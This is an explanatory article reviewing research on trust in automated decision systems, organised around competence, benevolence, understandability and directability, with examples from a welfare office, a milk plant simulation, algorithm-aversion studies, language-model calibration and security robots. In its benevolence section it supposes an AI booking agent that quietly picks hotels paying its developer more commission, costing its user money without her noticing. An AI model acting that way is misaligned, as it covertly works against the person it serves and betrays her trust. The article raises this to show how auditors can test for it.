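# Competence, benevolence, understandability and directability: four dimensions of trust in automated decisions

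## What are the four dimensions of trust, and where do they come from?

Competence, benevolence, understandability and directability are four things that people judge when they decide how far to trust an automated decision system. Such a system is software that makes a decision, or recommends one that a person usually follows, such as a program that scores loan applications, an autopilot, or an AI agent that books travel or moves money for its user. Competence is how reliably the system does its task to the required standard in the conditions where people use it. Benevolence is how far the system, or the people who build and run it, act for the good of the person who has to trust it. Understandability is how well a person can grasp what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Directability is how well a person can quickly control or influence the system when something goes wrong.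 In 2013, Robert Hoffman, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Al Underbrink brought together these four dimensions of trust between people and applied them to machines in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*.

Suppose a welfare office runs a system that compares the income families report with their tax records. One month it finds a mismatch for a family with two children and stops their benefit payment. An official sees a notice and can leave the payment stopped or restore it.

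If she leaves the payment stopped without opening the file, she may hold several beliefs about the system. She may think that the matching is usually right, even for a household like this one, where a parent is paid by the hour and the tax record is weeks behind. She may think that the agency bought the system to pay people what they are owed, rather than to save money on their paperwork errors. She may be able to see which two figures conflicted, and to predict that the system will stop next month's payment too unless someone corrects the record. And she may know that if the stop turns out to be wrong, she can restart the payment the same afternoon, before the rent is due. An official can hold some of these beliefs without the others. For example, she might find the matching accurate and the reasons clear, but still hesitate because a restart takes three weeks and a request to another department.

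### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Most researchers start from a definition of trust that comes from the study of managers and employees. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and accepts being vulnerable even if it can't monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. The official might face a reprimand or a bad conscience, and the family could lose its rent money.

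Trust differs from prediction because it involves accepting vulnerability. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves. Similarly, an official who knows that a software system stops a payment whenever a form arrives a day late can predict its behaviour and still be unwilling to let a family's income depend on it.

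Reliance is the behaviour of letting a system act or following its advice. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person compares their trust with the risk they see in the situation, and takes the risk only if the trust is greater. This risk excludes anything about the other party, such as its track record, because trust already covers that. So an official with the same level of trust in a system may let it cut a payment by twenty euros but check the file when it stops a payment altogether. A good outcome then improves her opinion of the system, and a bad one damages it, before she makes the next decision.

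*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed the research on trust between people and applied it to machines. It defined trust a little differently, as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves that person vulnerable. It drew on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Willingness is an intention, so defining trust as willingness places it one step later in this sequence than defining it as an attitude. Both definitions separate trust from behaviour, the distinction that matters most in practice.

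People often rely on things they don't trust. An official whose manager counts every reversed decision may think poorly of an automated system but let all its decisions stand. Similarly, Mayer and colleagues noted that employees may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish that colleague for harming them. Trust doesn't always lead to reliance either. Lee and See mentioned operators who trust the automation and intend to use it, but don't have enough time to engage it. A log of how often officials accept the system's decisions therefore records reliance, and researchers can learn only a little about trust from it.

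Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system that would justify trusting it, whether or not anyone does. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how trustworthy it is in the case at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the automation can do, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

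Trust can be about right overall and still be wrong in particular cases. Say the matching system is correct for 99 in 100 salaried families and 80 in 100 families paid by the hour, but the official trusts it about equally with both. Lee and See would say her trust has poor resolution, because a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to her trust. They also wanted trust to have specificity, which means it should attach to a particular function, such as reading tax records rather than scanned payslips, and should change when conditions do, for instance in the weeks after a tax deadline.

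Lee and See's diagram of calibration plots trust against the automation's capability, which they labelled trustworthiness. That seems too narrow, because a very capable system can serve somebody else's interests, and trust that matched its capability would then be a mistake. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, took calibration to be the match between believed and actual trustworthiness, and extended it to beliefs about what a machine's developers intended. This is better, though harder to measure, because an auditor can count wrong decisions, but it is much less clear what they would count to find out how benevolent a system is.

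Some differences in trust come from the person rather than the system. Mayer and colleagues included a propensity to trust, a stable trait that matters most before a person knows anything about the other party. Some evidence suggests that more trusting people are also more careful. Lee and See reported a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

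### Operators, overseers and decision subjects

Mayer and colleagues insisted on specifying who trusts whom, because writers who don't tend to switch from one relationship to another without noticing. In the welfare office, the official is an operator, a person who works with the system and uses its output. Her team leader may be an overseer, someone whose job is to monitor the system and intervene to prevent harm. The mother whose payment stopped is a decision subject, a person the system makes decisions about.

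The operator needs to know quickly whether this particular stop is right, because other cases are waiting. The overseer is looking for patterns, so an explanation of one case is less useful. If stops have doubled since the last software update and most of them fall on hourly workers, the overseer needs the power to suspend the matching for everyone. The mother needs a reason she can dispute and a person who can act on her objection. She has no screen and cannot override the system (replace its decision with a human one), so any directability she has depends on somebody else.

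The mother also never chose to rely on the system. Mayer and colleagues list a lack of alternatives among the reasons people cooperate without trust, and her case is a fairly clear example. They define benevolence as good will towards the particular person who trusts, so it has to be judged separately for each person. The official may rightly think that the system serves her and her agency well, but that gives the mother no reason to think it serves the mother.

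### From software agents to a list of four

The list began with work on software agents, programs that act with some independence on a person's behalf. *Toward Trustworthy Adjustable Autonomy in KAoS* (Bradshaw et al., 2005), first presented at a 2004 workshop, described trust in an agent as a matter of three judgements: whether the agent is competent, whether it is benevolent, and how quickly and reliably someone can bring it into compliance when things go wrong.

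The item about compliance fits what Bradshaw and colleagues were building. KAoS is a framework for setting policies that software agents must obey, and "adjustable autonomy" means that people can tighten or loosen the limits on an agent while it is running. The aim was to leave agents as much useful freedom as possible while keeping trust at an acceptable level. An owner might let an agent spend up to 500 euros because she knows she can cut the limit to zero at any moment. Her comfort with the 500-euro limit depends in large part on how quickly and reliably the cut takes effect, which is an ordinary engineering question.

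Hoffman, Johnson, Bradshaw and Underbrink (2013) added understandability and called the item about control "directability". They presented the four as factors of trust between people, but the two sources they cited support this less well than it appears. The KAoS paper, which shares an author with theirs, is about software agents, and *On-line trust* (Corritore, Kracher and Wiedenbeck, 2003) is about trust between people and websites that provide information or handle transactions.

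Corritore and colleagues started from earlier definitions of offline trust, but their model has three factors: perceived credibility, perceived ease of use and perceived risk. Credibility plausibly covers competence and benevolence. Researchers at Yale in the 1950s, whose work Mayer and colleagues discussed, had already divided it into expertise and the absence of a motive to lie, which come close to those two dimensions. Ease of use is a poor stand-in for understandability, since customers can find a shopping site very easy to use without knowing how it sets its prices. The model has no factor for directability. Linking it to perceived risk would take a further argument, such as that people see less risk where they can step in.

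Other research on people gives good support for competence and benevolence. Mayer and colleagues tabulated 23 earlier accounts of what leads to trust. About half name ability, competence or expertise, and about as many name benevolence or something similar, such as good intentions, altruism or loyalty. Understandability has a clearer precedent in engineering. Lee and See pointed to Thomas Sheridan, who used the term in 1992 for relations between people and automation. The closest thing to directability among the 23 accounts is from the economist Partha Dasgupta, who in 1988 listed a credible threat of punishment. Such a threat influences people by deterring them, which doesn't work on a tax-matching program.

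Hoffman and his co-authors warned that the analogy with trust between people can mislead. Earlier work by Mayer and colleagues gives a reason to take this warning seriously, because they restricted their definition of trust to parties who seem to act with a will of their own. They wrote that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the rain. It is debatable whether a benefit system fits this definition. Lucas and colleagues avoided the question by treating a machine as an extension of its designers and of the employers who adopt it, so that workers can infer what the machine "would intend" from what those people intend.

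Trust in machines may also develop in a different order from trust in people. Mayer and colleagues proposed, without testing it, that integrity matters most early in a relationship and that benevolence gains weight as the parties get to know each other. Lucas and colleagues wrote that people tend to assume from the outset that a machine has a good purpose, and often that it performs almost perfectly, until they see an error. This contrast is not settled. Lee and See cited a 1988 field study by Shoshana Zuboff in which operators of new technology began with trial and error, then came to understand how it worked, and only then developed faith in it. Other researchers have described roughly the same path for couples.

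### The four beside the older schemes

Mayer and colleagues reduced their 23 accounts to three characteristics that make a person seem trustworthy. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence within a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the person seems to want to do good to the trusting party, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means following principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. Lee and See matched these with three kinds of information about automation: performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers developed it).

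| What the person judges | The four dimensions (2013) | Bradshaw and colleagues | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well it does the task | Competence | Competence | Ability | Performance |
| Whose good it serves | Benevolence | Benevolence | Benevolence | Purpose |
| Whether its workings make sense | Understandability | No counterpart | No counterpart | Process (in part) |
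| Whether it keeps to acceptable principles | No counterpart | No counterpart | Integrity | Process (in part) |
| Whether someone can bring it under control | Directability | Rapid and reliable compliance | No counterpart | No counterpart |

Only the top row is a close match. In the benevolence row, Lee and See defined purpose as the degree to which people use the automation within the designers' intent. If the designers intended to reduce spending on benefits, a system that does so serves its purpose exactly, but the family has no grounds for thinking it benevolent.

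Process appears twice because Lee and See linked it to both integrity and understandability. They defined it as whether the algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals, and matched this with integrity. They also likened it to Sheridan's understandability, because operators tend to trust algorithms they can understand. These properties are different, since a rule that stops every payment when a form is a day late is very easy to understand, but the official may still find it indefensible.

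Integrity is not one of the four dimensions, and its meaning had already narrowed when researchers applied it to machines. Lucas and colleagues explained it as consistency, meaning whether the system has the right "recipe" and follows it every time. Mayer and colleagues had rejected that reading because a person can be consistently selfish. They required principles that the trusting party accepts. Someone working with the four dimensions could put part of integrity under benevolence, but the two differ. A caseworker who bends the rules for a family she likes is benevolent towards that family but shows little integrity. A system can also apply the same fair rule to every claimant without having a special attachment to any of them.

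The boundaries between rows also depend a good deal on who draws them. Both teams tried to absorb the management researcher Mishra's four dimensions of trust, which were competence, reliability, openness and concern. Mayer and colleagues put reliability under integrity, and openness under integrity or benevolence, while Lee and See put reliability under performance and openness under process. Questionnaires are needed to find out whether people who use these systems make four separate judgements, because sorting concepts by hand cannot show this.

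Neither of the older schemes includes directability. For Mayer and colleagues, the omission follows from their definition of trust, which holds whether or not the trusting party has control. Detweiler and Broekens, in *Trust in Online Technology*, similarly listed a perceived lack of control over the other party among the conditions that make trust necessary. On that view, an official who can restart a payment within a minute has less need to trust the system, whereas Bradshaw and colleagues would count that ability as one of her reasons for trusting it.

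## Does trust follow how good a system is at its task?

Older schemes of trust agree most closely on competence, which was for a long time nearly the only dimension studied. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes early models of trust in automation, in which trust rises and falls with how well a system does its job. Experiments since the 1990s mostly support this, but people base their trust on the signs of competence they happen to see, which can differ a lot from the system's actual competence.

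### What a single accuracy figure hides

A system can run for years without breaking down and still be poor at its task. For example, a matching program that never crashes may still order the wrong payments stopped every morning. Competence also varies with conditions, as it did between the salaried and hourly families, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this variation.

Suppose a benefit system decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. The 1,000 cases include 100 unusual ones, and the system gets only 70 of those right.

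| Cases | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | An official who expects 95% is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 880 | 20 | 97.8% | 2.8 points too low |
| Unusual | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 25 points too high |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% | correct |

An official who expects the system to be right 95% of the time, whatever the case, is perfectly calibrated on average, because she trusts it slightly too little in the 900 ordinary cases and far too much in the 100 unusual ones. But the unusual cases contain 30 of the 50 errors, and she can't tell from the 95% figure that she should check those cases first. If she has time to check 100 files, she will find about five errors by picking files at random and 30 by checking the unusual ones.

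The figure also depends on the mix of cases. If a factory closes and 300 of the next 1,000 cases are unusual, the same software will get about 894 right, so it will have become less competent at the work this office gives it.

Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues' *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which programs that analyse faces misclassified darker-skinned women significantly more often than lighter-skinned men. A buyer who saw only the programs' overall accuracy would not have known about this difference.

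### The milk plant

Most later work builds on an experiment that Muir and Moray (1996) reported in *Trust in automation. Part II*. They asked operators to run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and to rate their trust in its automation as they went along. A pump moved raw milk from a vat to a heater, and operators could leave the pump on automatic or control it by hand. Milk heated to the right temperature became finished product, milk that was too hot went to waste, and milk that was too cool went round again.

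In the experiment, the pump could deliver the wrong amount of milk, its display could show the wrong rate, or both. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and gives the details. The pump either delivered what the operator requested, delivered 10% more every time, or varied at random around the target. The display was accurate, 10% too high, or random. Each operator ran all nine combinations of pump and display.

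Muir and Moray found that operators' trust rested mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Operators used the automation they trusted and otherwise took over by hand. This is good evidence that trust follows competence, at least when people can watch a machine work for hours and have a real alternative.

Other results complicate this. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of a component also spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. In a welfare office, a run of bad matches for hourly workers would lower the official's trust in matches for salaried workers, even though the system is excellent at those. It would not lower her trust in a separate program that scans payslips.

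Operators also monitored the automation less the more they trusted it. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but people who trust a system therefore see fewer of its errors, and their trust can stay high after it is no longer warranted.

FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one replication of the milk plant experiment and marks it as failed. The failure concerns a claim different from the findings above, about what trust depends on as a person gets to know a machine. Muir and Moray had found that faith in the machine's future behaviour predicted trust at first, then its dependability, and later its predictability. In Lee's replication with 12 students, dependability was the best predictor throughout.

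Lee concluded that faults, and the type of fault, can have relatively small effects on trust in this kind of task. This seems to conflict with the claim that any sign of incompetence matters. However, Lee chose the number of students needed to detect a link between faith and trust, so the study may have been too small to show differences between faults.

Trust can also recover after a fault. Lee describes a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray in which trust fell when a fault appeared, then partly recovered even though the fault continued. In later driving studies, trust returned fully after a period without errors. People who can see a fault and learn to work around it seem to treat it as another property of the machine.

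The link between trust and use is weaker outside the dairy. Lockey and colleagues report a large street game in which teams often ignored entirely accurate automated advice, even though the organisers had told them they needed it to progress. They also cite research in which people considered an AI system untrustworthy after it made errors but still followed its instructions.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

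Most people who use an automated decision system see only a handful of its decisions, some of them wrong. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies of this situation with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They initially assumed that the aid was reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve it.

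*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people would choose a statistical model's predictions over a human's. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the applicant had ranked among their classmates. The model made predictions from the same kind of facts. Before the main task, one group made 15 predictions and learned the true answers, a second watched the model do this, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, which was a dollar for each of ten predictions that came within five percentiles of the truth.

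The model was clearly better than people at the task. Across the studies that used this task, its predictions correlated with the true results at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for people's predictions. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by choosing the model and $1.38 by choosing themselves. But participants who had watched the model were much less likely to choose it than those who had not. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among those who had seen nothing and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

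The same thing happened when people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which they made almost twice as much error as the model. It also happened when participants chose between the model and another person, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both perform. The 610 who saw the model do better were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it work. This difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

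In the largest study, with 1,036 participants, experience made estimates of the model's performance more accurate on one measure but less accurate on another, so a failure of calibration does not fully describe the result. Participants who had seen nothing expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had watched it expected about 15. The true figure was six. But those who had seen both the model's and human forecasts overestimated the model's average error more than those who had seen nothing. They put it at 6.5 ranks, and the inexperienced group put it at 5.1. The actual error was about 4.3.

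A person choosing between two forecasters needs to know which is better, and learning that one is worse than she had imagined doesn't help much. Participants lowered their opinion of the model more than their opinion of the human. Most of those who ended up equally confident in both picked the human.

One possible reason is that people expect humans to improve. Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that were true, a person's error would be a weaker guide to future performance than a fixed formula's error. This does little to justify preferring human judgement in these studies, where the human predictions stayed worse. It may be a better justification elsewhere, because an official can correct a colleague who misreads a tax record but usually has no way to correct the software. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst,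 Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly.

### Algorithm appreciation

Many writers cited the 2015 studies as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found something close to the opposite. Their participants made a numerical estimate, received advice, and could then revise the estimate. The measure was how far they moved towards the advice:

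weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, is told 163 as advice, and changes the guess to 153, the weight given to the advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. Someone who ignores the advice gives it a weight of 0%.

All participants in an experiment received the same advice, and only its label changed. In the photograph task, participants gave the advice an average weight of 45% when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 30% when it was labeled as coming from other people. For predictions of how songs would rank in the charts, the figures were 37% and 21%. Even for predictions of whether one stranger would be attracted to another, they were 38% and 26%. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected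 people to prefer the human advice.

This is clear evidence that trust can change when competence does not, since the number on the screen was the same, but it does not mean that people trusted the algorithm too much. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314 people and that the human advice came from one person picked at random. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved about halfway towards the single person's estimate and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% towards the person's and 34% towards the algorithm's, so they preferred the algorithm but gave it only about a third of the weight it deserved.

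### What reconciles the two results

The most convincing explanation is timing. Logg and colleagues measured what people do before they see an algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst and colleagues measured what changes afterwards. In the 2015 studies too, participants with no experience of the model either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. On this account, people start with a favourable view of algorithms and quickly lose it after seeing mistakes, which also fits Dzindolet and colleagues' findings with the camouflaged soldiers.

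Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and let people choose before seeing any results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. So some apparent dislike of algorithms is probably a preference for one's own opinion.

Differences in subject matter explain less than one might expect. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research showing that people avoid algorithms for medical decisions and hesitate to use them for tasks that seem subjective. But Logg and colleagues found that people preferred the algorithm for judging romantic attraction, which is highly subjective. Medical decisions may differ because the human alternative is a trained doctor rather than a stranger from an online survey.

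Some findings don't fit the timing explanation. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an expert system's advice after seeing it err. In another of Logg and colleagues' own experiments, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, although they had received no feedback on the algorithm. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of 301 ordinary participants, who had listened to it. Professionals like these often oversee automated decisions, so results from online volunteers may overstate how readily overseers will accept a system's output.

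People see too few decisions to judge a system well, and telling them how reliable it is has had mixed results. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice. In a 2008 study of an aid for telling friend from foe in combat, people who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than people who didn't. Neither result helps much with the unusual cases in the benefit office, because an official who learns that the system is 95% accurate overall still needs a separate figure for the 100 cases where it is 70% accurate.

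### False alarms and misses

Many automated decision systems look for something rare, such as a fraudulent claim or a failing engine. Such a system can raise a false alarm, reporting a problem that isn't there, or it can miss a real one. An accuracy figure counts both kinds of error together, although people experience them very differently.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 benefit payments are wrong. A system flags nine of the ten, but it also flags 49 correct payments. That is 50 errors in 1,000, so the system is 95% accurate, like the one in the earlier example. But only nine of the 58 flagged payments that reach the official are actually wrong. She will spend most of her morning confirming that families did nothing wrong, and she could reasonably come to think the system is hopeless.

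Now suppose that an engineer makes the system more cautious about flagging payments, so that it flags four of the ten wrong payments and only four correct ones. Accuracy rises to 99%, and the official's trust probably rises too, because half of the flags now identify wrong payments. However, the system now misses six wrong payments instead of one, and nobody in the office is likely to notice, because missed cases never appear on the official's screen. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It is clearly an improvement for a family whose payment would otherwise have stopped by mistake, but a similar change to an engine alarm could be disastrous because the alarm would miss more real faults.

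The two errors should also affect different parts of the official's behaviour. Frequent false alarms give her a reason to respond slowly to flags or dismiss them, while misses, if she learns about them, give her a reason to look at cases the system has not flagged. A single trust rating can't distinguish an official who ignores flags from one who accepts every flag and also searches the remaining files.

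Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, complained that earlier work had concentrated on the overall error rate, offered little more than suggestions about false alarms and misses, and almost completely ignored when errors occur. Lockey and colleagues report that unreliable performance early in a person's experience with a system may damage trust more than later failures. A new system that mishandles a batch of unusual cases in its first week could therefore lose more trust than if it had made the same errors after a year of good decisions.

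People may also respond to alarms and little else. In an experiment by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, participants seemed to respond only to how often the alarm went off, whatever the automation was doing. The researchers suggested that this was because the rewards were simple and there was no explicit penalty for trusting the automation. This is a reason for caution about laboratory studies in general, since trust involves accepting vulnerability and participants often have little to lose by following a bad alarm.

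### Trust and accuracy in language models

Competence is harder to judge in language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents. An operator can check how much milk a pump delivers. But people often ask chatbots about subjects they know little about, so they have trouble checking the answers, and the wrong answers are as well written as the right ones.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal probabilities were, so the text did not convey information that the models had. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When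 the researchers changed the wording to express more doubt where the model's internal confidence was low, people overestimated accuracy less and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When its answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people were less confident in the system and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were more accurate, though they still accepted some of the system's wrong answers.

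The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested are at least two years old, and current ones answer such questions correctly much more often. That leaves less room to overestimate their accuracy, so general overestimation should have shrunk. But the effect of length and tone doesn't depend on how often the model is right, so higher accuracy wouldn't reduce it. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice, because they are rarer and more likely to occur in unusual cases.

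A human-like manner can also limit how much trust falls when a system performs badly. Lockey and colleagues describe research on virtual agents whose reliability declined over time. People expected less of the more human-like agent at first, but as the agents got worse, they lost less trust in it than in a machine-like one. In that comparison, a human-like manner weakened the link between trust and competence that Muir and Moray had found with a pump.

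When AI agents carry out actions, users can take longer to discover errors. If an agent books a hotel in the wrong town, its user may not find out until the evening of arrival, after the agent has made dozens of other bookings and payments. Until then, the user has seen no errors, like Logg and colleagues' participants, who were inclined to trust the machine. The milk plant results suggest that the user will also check the agent's work less and less.

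## Can an automated system be benevolent, and towards whom?

An AI agent that books hotels could serve its developer at its user's expense without making a mistake she would notice. Suppose two hotels suit her equally well. One costs 100 euros a night and pays the developer a commission of 5 euros, while the other costs 120 euros and pays 18. If the agent always picks the second, she gets a clean room in the right town on the right dates, but pays 20 euros a night more than she needed to.

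Researchers disagree about whether "benevolence" is the right word for what this agent lacks. Some use it to mean freedom from malicious intent, some the designer's good purpose, and some a quality that people attribute to a machine whether or not the machine has it.

### What benevolence could mean in a machine

Bradshaw and colleagues included benevolence in their account of trust in software agents and took it to mean freedom from malicious intent. This makes sense for programs from strangers, who may have written them to steal data. But it is a very low standard. A pocket calculator meets it, and so does the hotel agent, since nobody involved wishes the traveller any harm.

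Lee and See's scheme suggests treating benevolence as the designer's purpose, which is more demanding. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of research on people who work alongside autonomous machines, reports the view that automation has no intentions of its own, so anyone who calls it benevolent is judging its designer. An investigator can then look for evidence in contracts and budgets, where the hotel commission would appear. But a system often answers to several parties, who can want different things. One company develops the agent, another may offer it to customers, and the traveller gives it instructions. The finished product may also fail to reflect a designer's good purpose, which happens fairly often with systems that learn their behaviour from data.

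Researchers can measure attributed benevolence with a questionnaire, and it helps to explain what people do, but it doesn't show whether a system deserves their trust. The hotel agent could overcharge its users and still count as benevolent in this sense, if it writes warm messages and they rate it as caring. To judge whether users' trust is calibrated, researchers need to compare it with something other than their perceptions.

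Johnson and Bradshaw argued in *The Role of Interdependence in Trust* (2021) that machines have no desires, so it is wishful to talk of benevolence as something engineers can build in. Their objection carries some weight because both had helped write the 2013 list that applied benevolence to machines. It also follows from the definition that Mayer and colleagues gave, in which a benevolent party *wants* to do good to the person who trusts it.

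But the traveller's complaint doesn't depend on whether the agent has desires. The agent ranks hotels by a rule that favours either her or the developer. A system has goals in this limited sense whenever its rules or training steer it towards some results rather than others, and those results can be good or bad for the person who relies on it. Johnson and Bradshaw are probably right about the psychology, and the word "benevolence" does invite people to imagine a kindly machine, but whether the agent's rule favours the traveller is still a real property of the agent.

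An auditor can also measure benevolence, at least in simple cases. She could give the agent 200 bookings in which the better hotel for the traveller pays the lower commission, and record how often the agent chooses it. The test needs this conflict of interest because, if the better hotel always paid the higher commission, an agent that chose hotels only by commission would look perfectly benevolent.

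### Atkinson's study for the US Air Force

Ordinary testing would not catch the hotel agent either. In MIRI's *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems* (2014), an interview for a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, Atkinson pointed out that testing and formal methods (mathematical checks that a program meets its specification) deal with flaws in design and implementation. They help a system more reliably do what its designers specified, even if that is to maximise commission.

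Atkinson studied benevolence for three years, to April 2015, with funding from the US Air Force, which expected to depend on increasingly intelligent autonomous systems. In *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems*, Atkinson (2015) treated benevolence as a structure of beliefs that one party holds about another. To call the other benevolent, a person must believe that it is concerned about her needs, doesn't mean to exploit her dependence, is credible, and hides no wish to harm her. She must also believe that it is inclined to act in her favour, will do so when the occasion arises, won't drop the intention later, and is competent enough to do her some good. Without these beliefs, Atkinson wrote, she is attributing some other quality, such as helpfulness.

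Although neither factor is sufficient by itself, people judge another party as more benevolent when it is similar to them, for example in attitudes and preferences, or when there is evidence that it is acting against its own interest. People see a firefighter who enters a burning building as benevolent partly because she could die there. A robot has no interests to give up, so it is hard to see what the equivalent would be.

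In this analysis, benevolence means much more than freedom from malice, but it also includes competence and predictability, so it can't be wholly separate from the other dimensions. The analysis also doesn't answer Johnson and Bradshaw's objection, because most of the beliefs are about motives. Atkinson hoped to solve this problem by linking each belief to an internal state of a machine that engineers could measure. The project produced a preliminary mapping for part of the structure, but researchers didn't yet understand the internal workings of autonomous systems well enough to measure the states.

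The project also ran an online survey of specialists in autonomous systems and people who help decide whether organisations adopt them. Respondents rated the importance of 28 qualities that an autonomous agent might have, then completed standard questionnaires about personality, openness to innovation and willingness to take risks. They then read six scenarios with different kinds and amounts of risk, and chose in each whether to rely on a human, an autonomous system or some other agent.

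When participants rated the qualities in the abstract, they ranked the ability to achieve the desired result and not causing harm highest, much as people do when they judge other people. But Atkinson found no significant correlation between these ratings and participants' decisions to delegate in the scenarios. No single quality raised delegation in every scenario. Which qualities mattered depended on the situation and the person. Extraversion, openness and conscientiousness were important in some scenarios, while tolerance for particular risks was dominant in others.

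Atkinson took the result to mean that some beliefs influence a decision without coming to mind when people reflect on what they value. That is plausible, although the decisions were hypothetical and nobody had anything to lose. The survey provides little evidence about benevolence itself, because the 28 qualities came under competence, predictability, openness and safety. Its main lesson is that if experts can't say which qualities will sway them, a poll in which people say they want caring machines is weak evidence that care affects what they do.

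Atkinson's team designed a second experiment to test benevolence directly. They simulated a warehouse disaster, with cues meant to make participants feel in danger and robots that offered to rescue them. Human rescuers know that frightened victims sometimes refuse to cooperate until they trust the person helping them. The team wanted to know whether people would be more willing to go with a robot that seemed benevolent, but the project ended before the trials were complete.

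### Robots that announce their intentions

Later experiments did vary what people believed about a robot's intentions. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 people watched a video of a robot that checked visitors' credentials at an entrance. It let visitors through if it could verify their credentials and otherwise told them to go back to the security checkpoint. The robot carried a nonlethal weapon and used it on one of the three visitors, who was working for the researchers. Each group saw either a reliable or an unreliable robot and was given one of four statements about its social intent.

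The robot's reliability affected both how trustworthy people thought it was and how willing they were to be vulnerable to it. Its stated intent also affected how trustworthy they thought it was. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* adds that people believed more strongly in the robot's benevolence and integrity when its stated intent was self-sacrifice than when it stated other intents. This fits Atkinson's point about acting against one's own interest, although the robot had no life to sacrifice.

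Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, ran a similar experiment with 340 online participants and also varied how much authority the robot had to decide for itself. People trusted the robot more when it was described as benevolent than when it was described as protecting itself. The two factors interacted, and they concluded that intent may matter most when a robot has discretion over how to carry it out. That seems reasonable, since a machine's supposed intentions can't affect what it does if it can only follow a fixed procedure.

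Both experiments are good evidence that people attribute benevolence to machines and that this affects trust. It is slightly alarming that a one-sentence description was enough to produce the effect, since any manufacturer can write one. In both experiments, participants were more in favour of using the robot in a military setting than in public. They were also only spectators, and a visitor whom the robot shoots has a better claim to judge its benevolence than they do.

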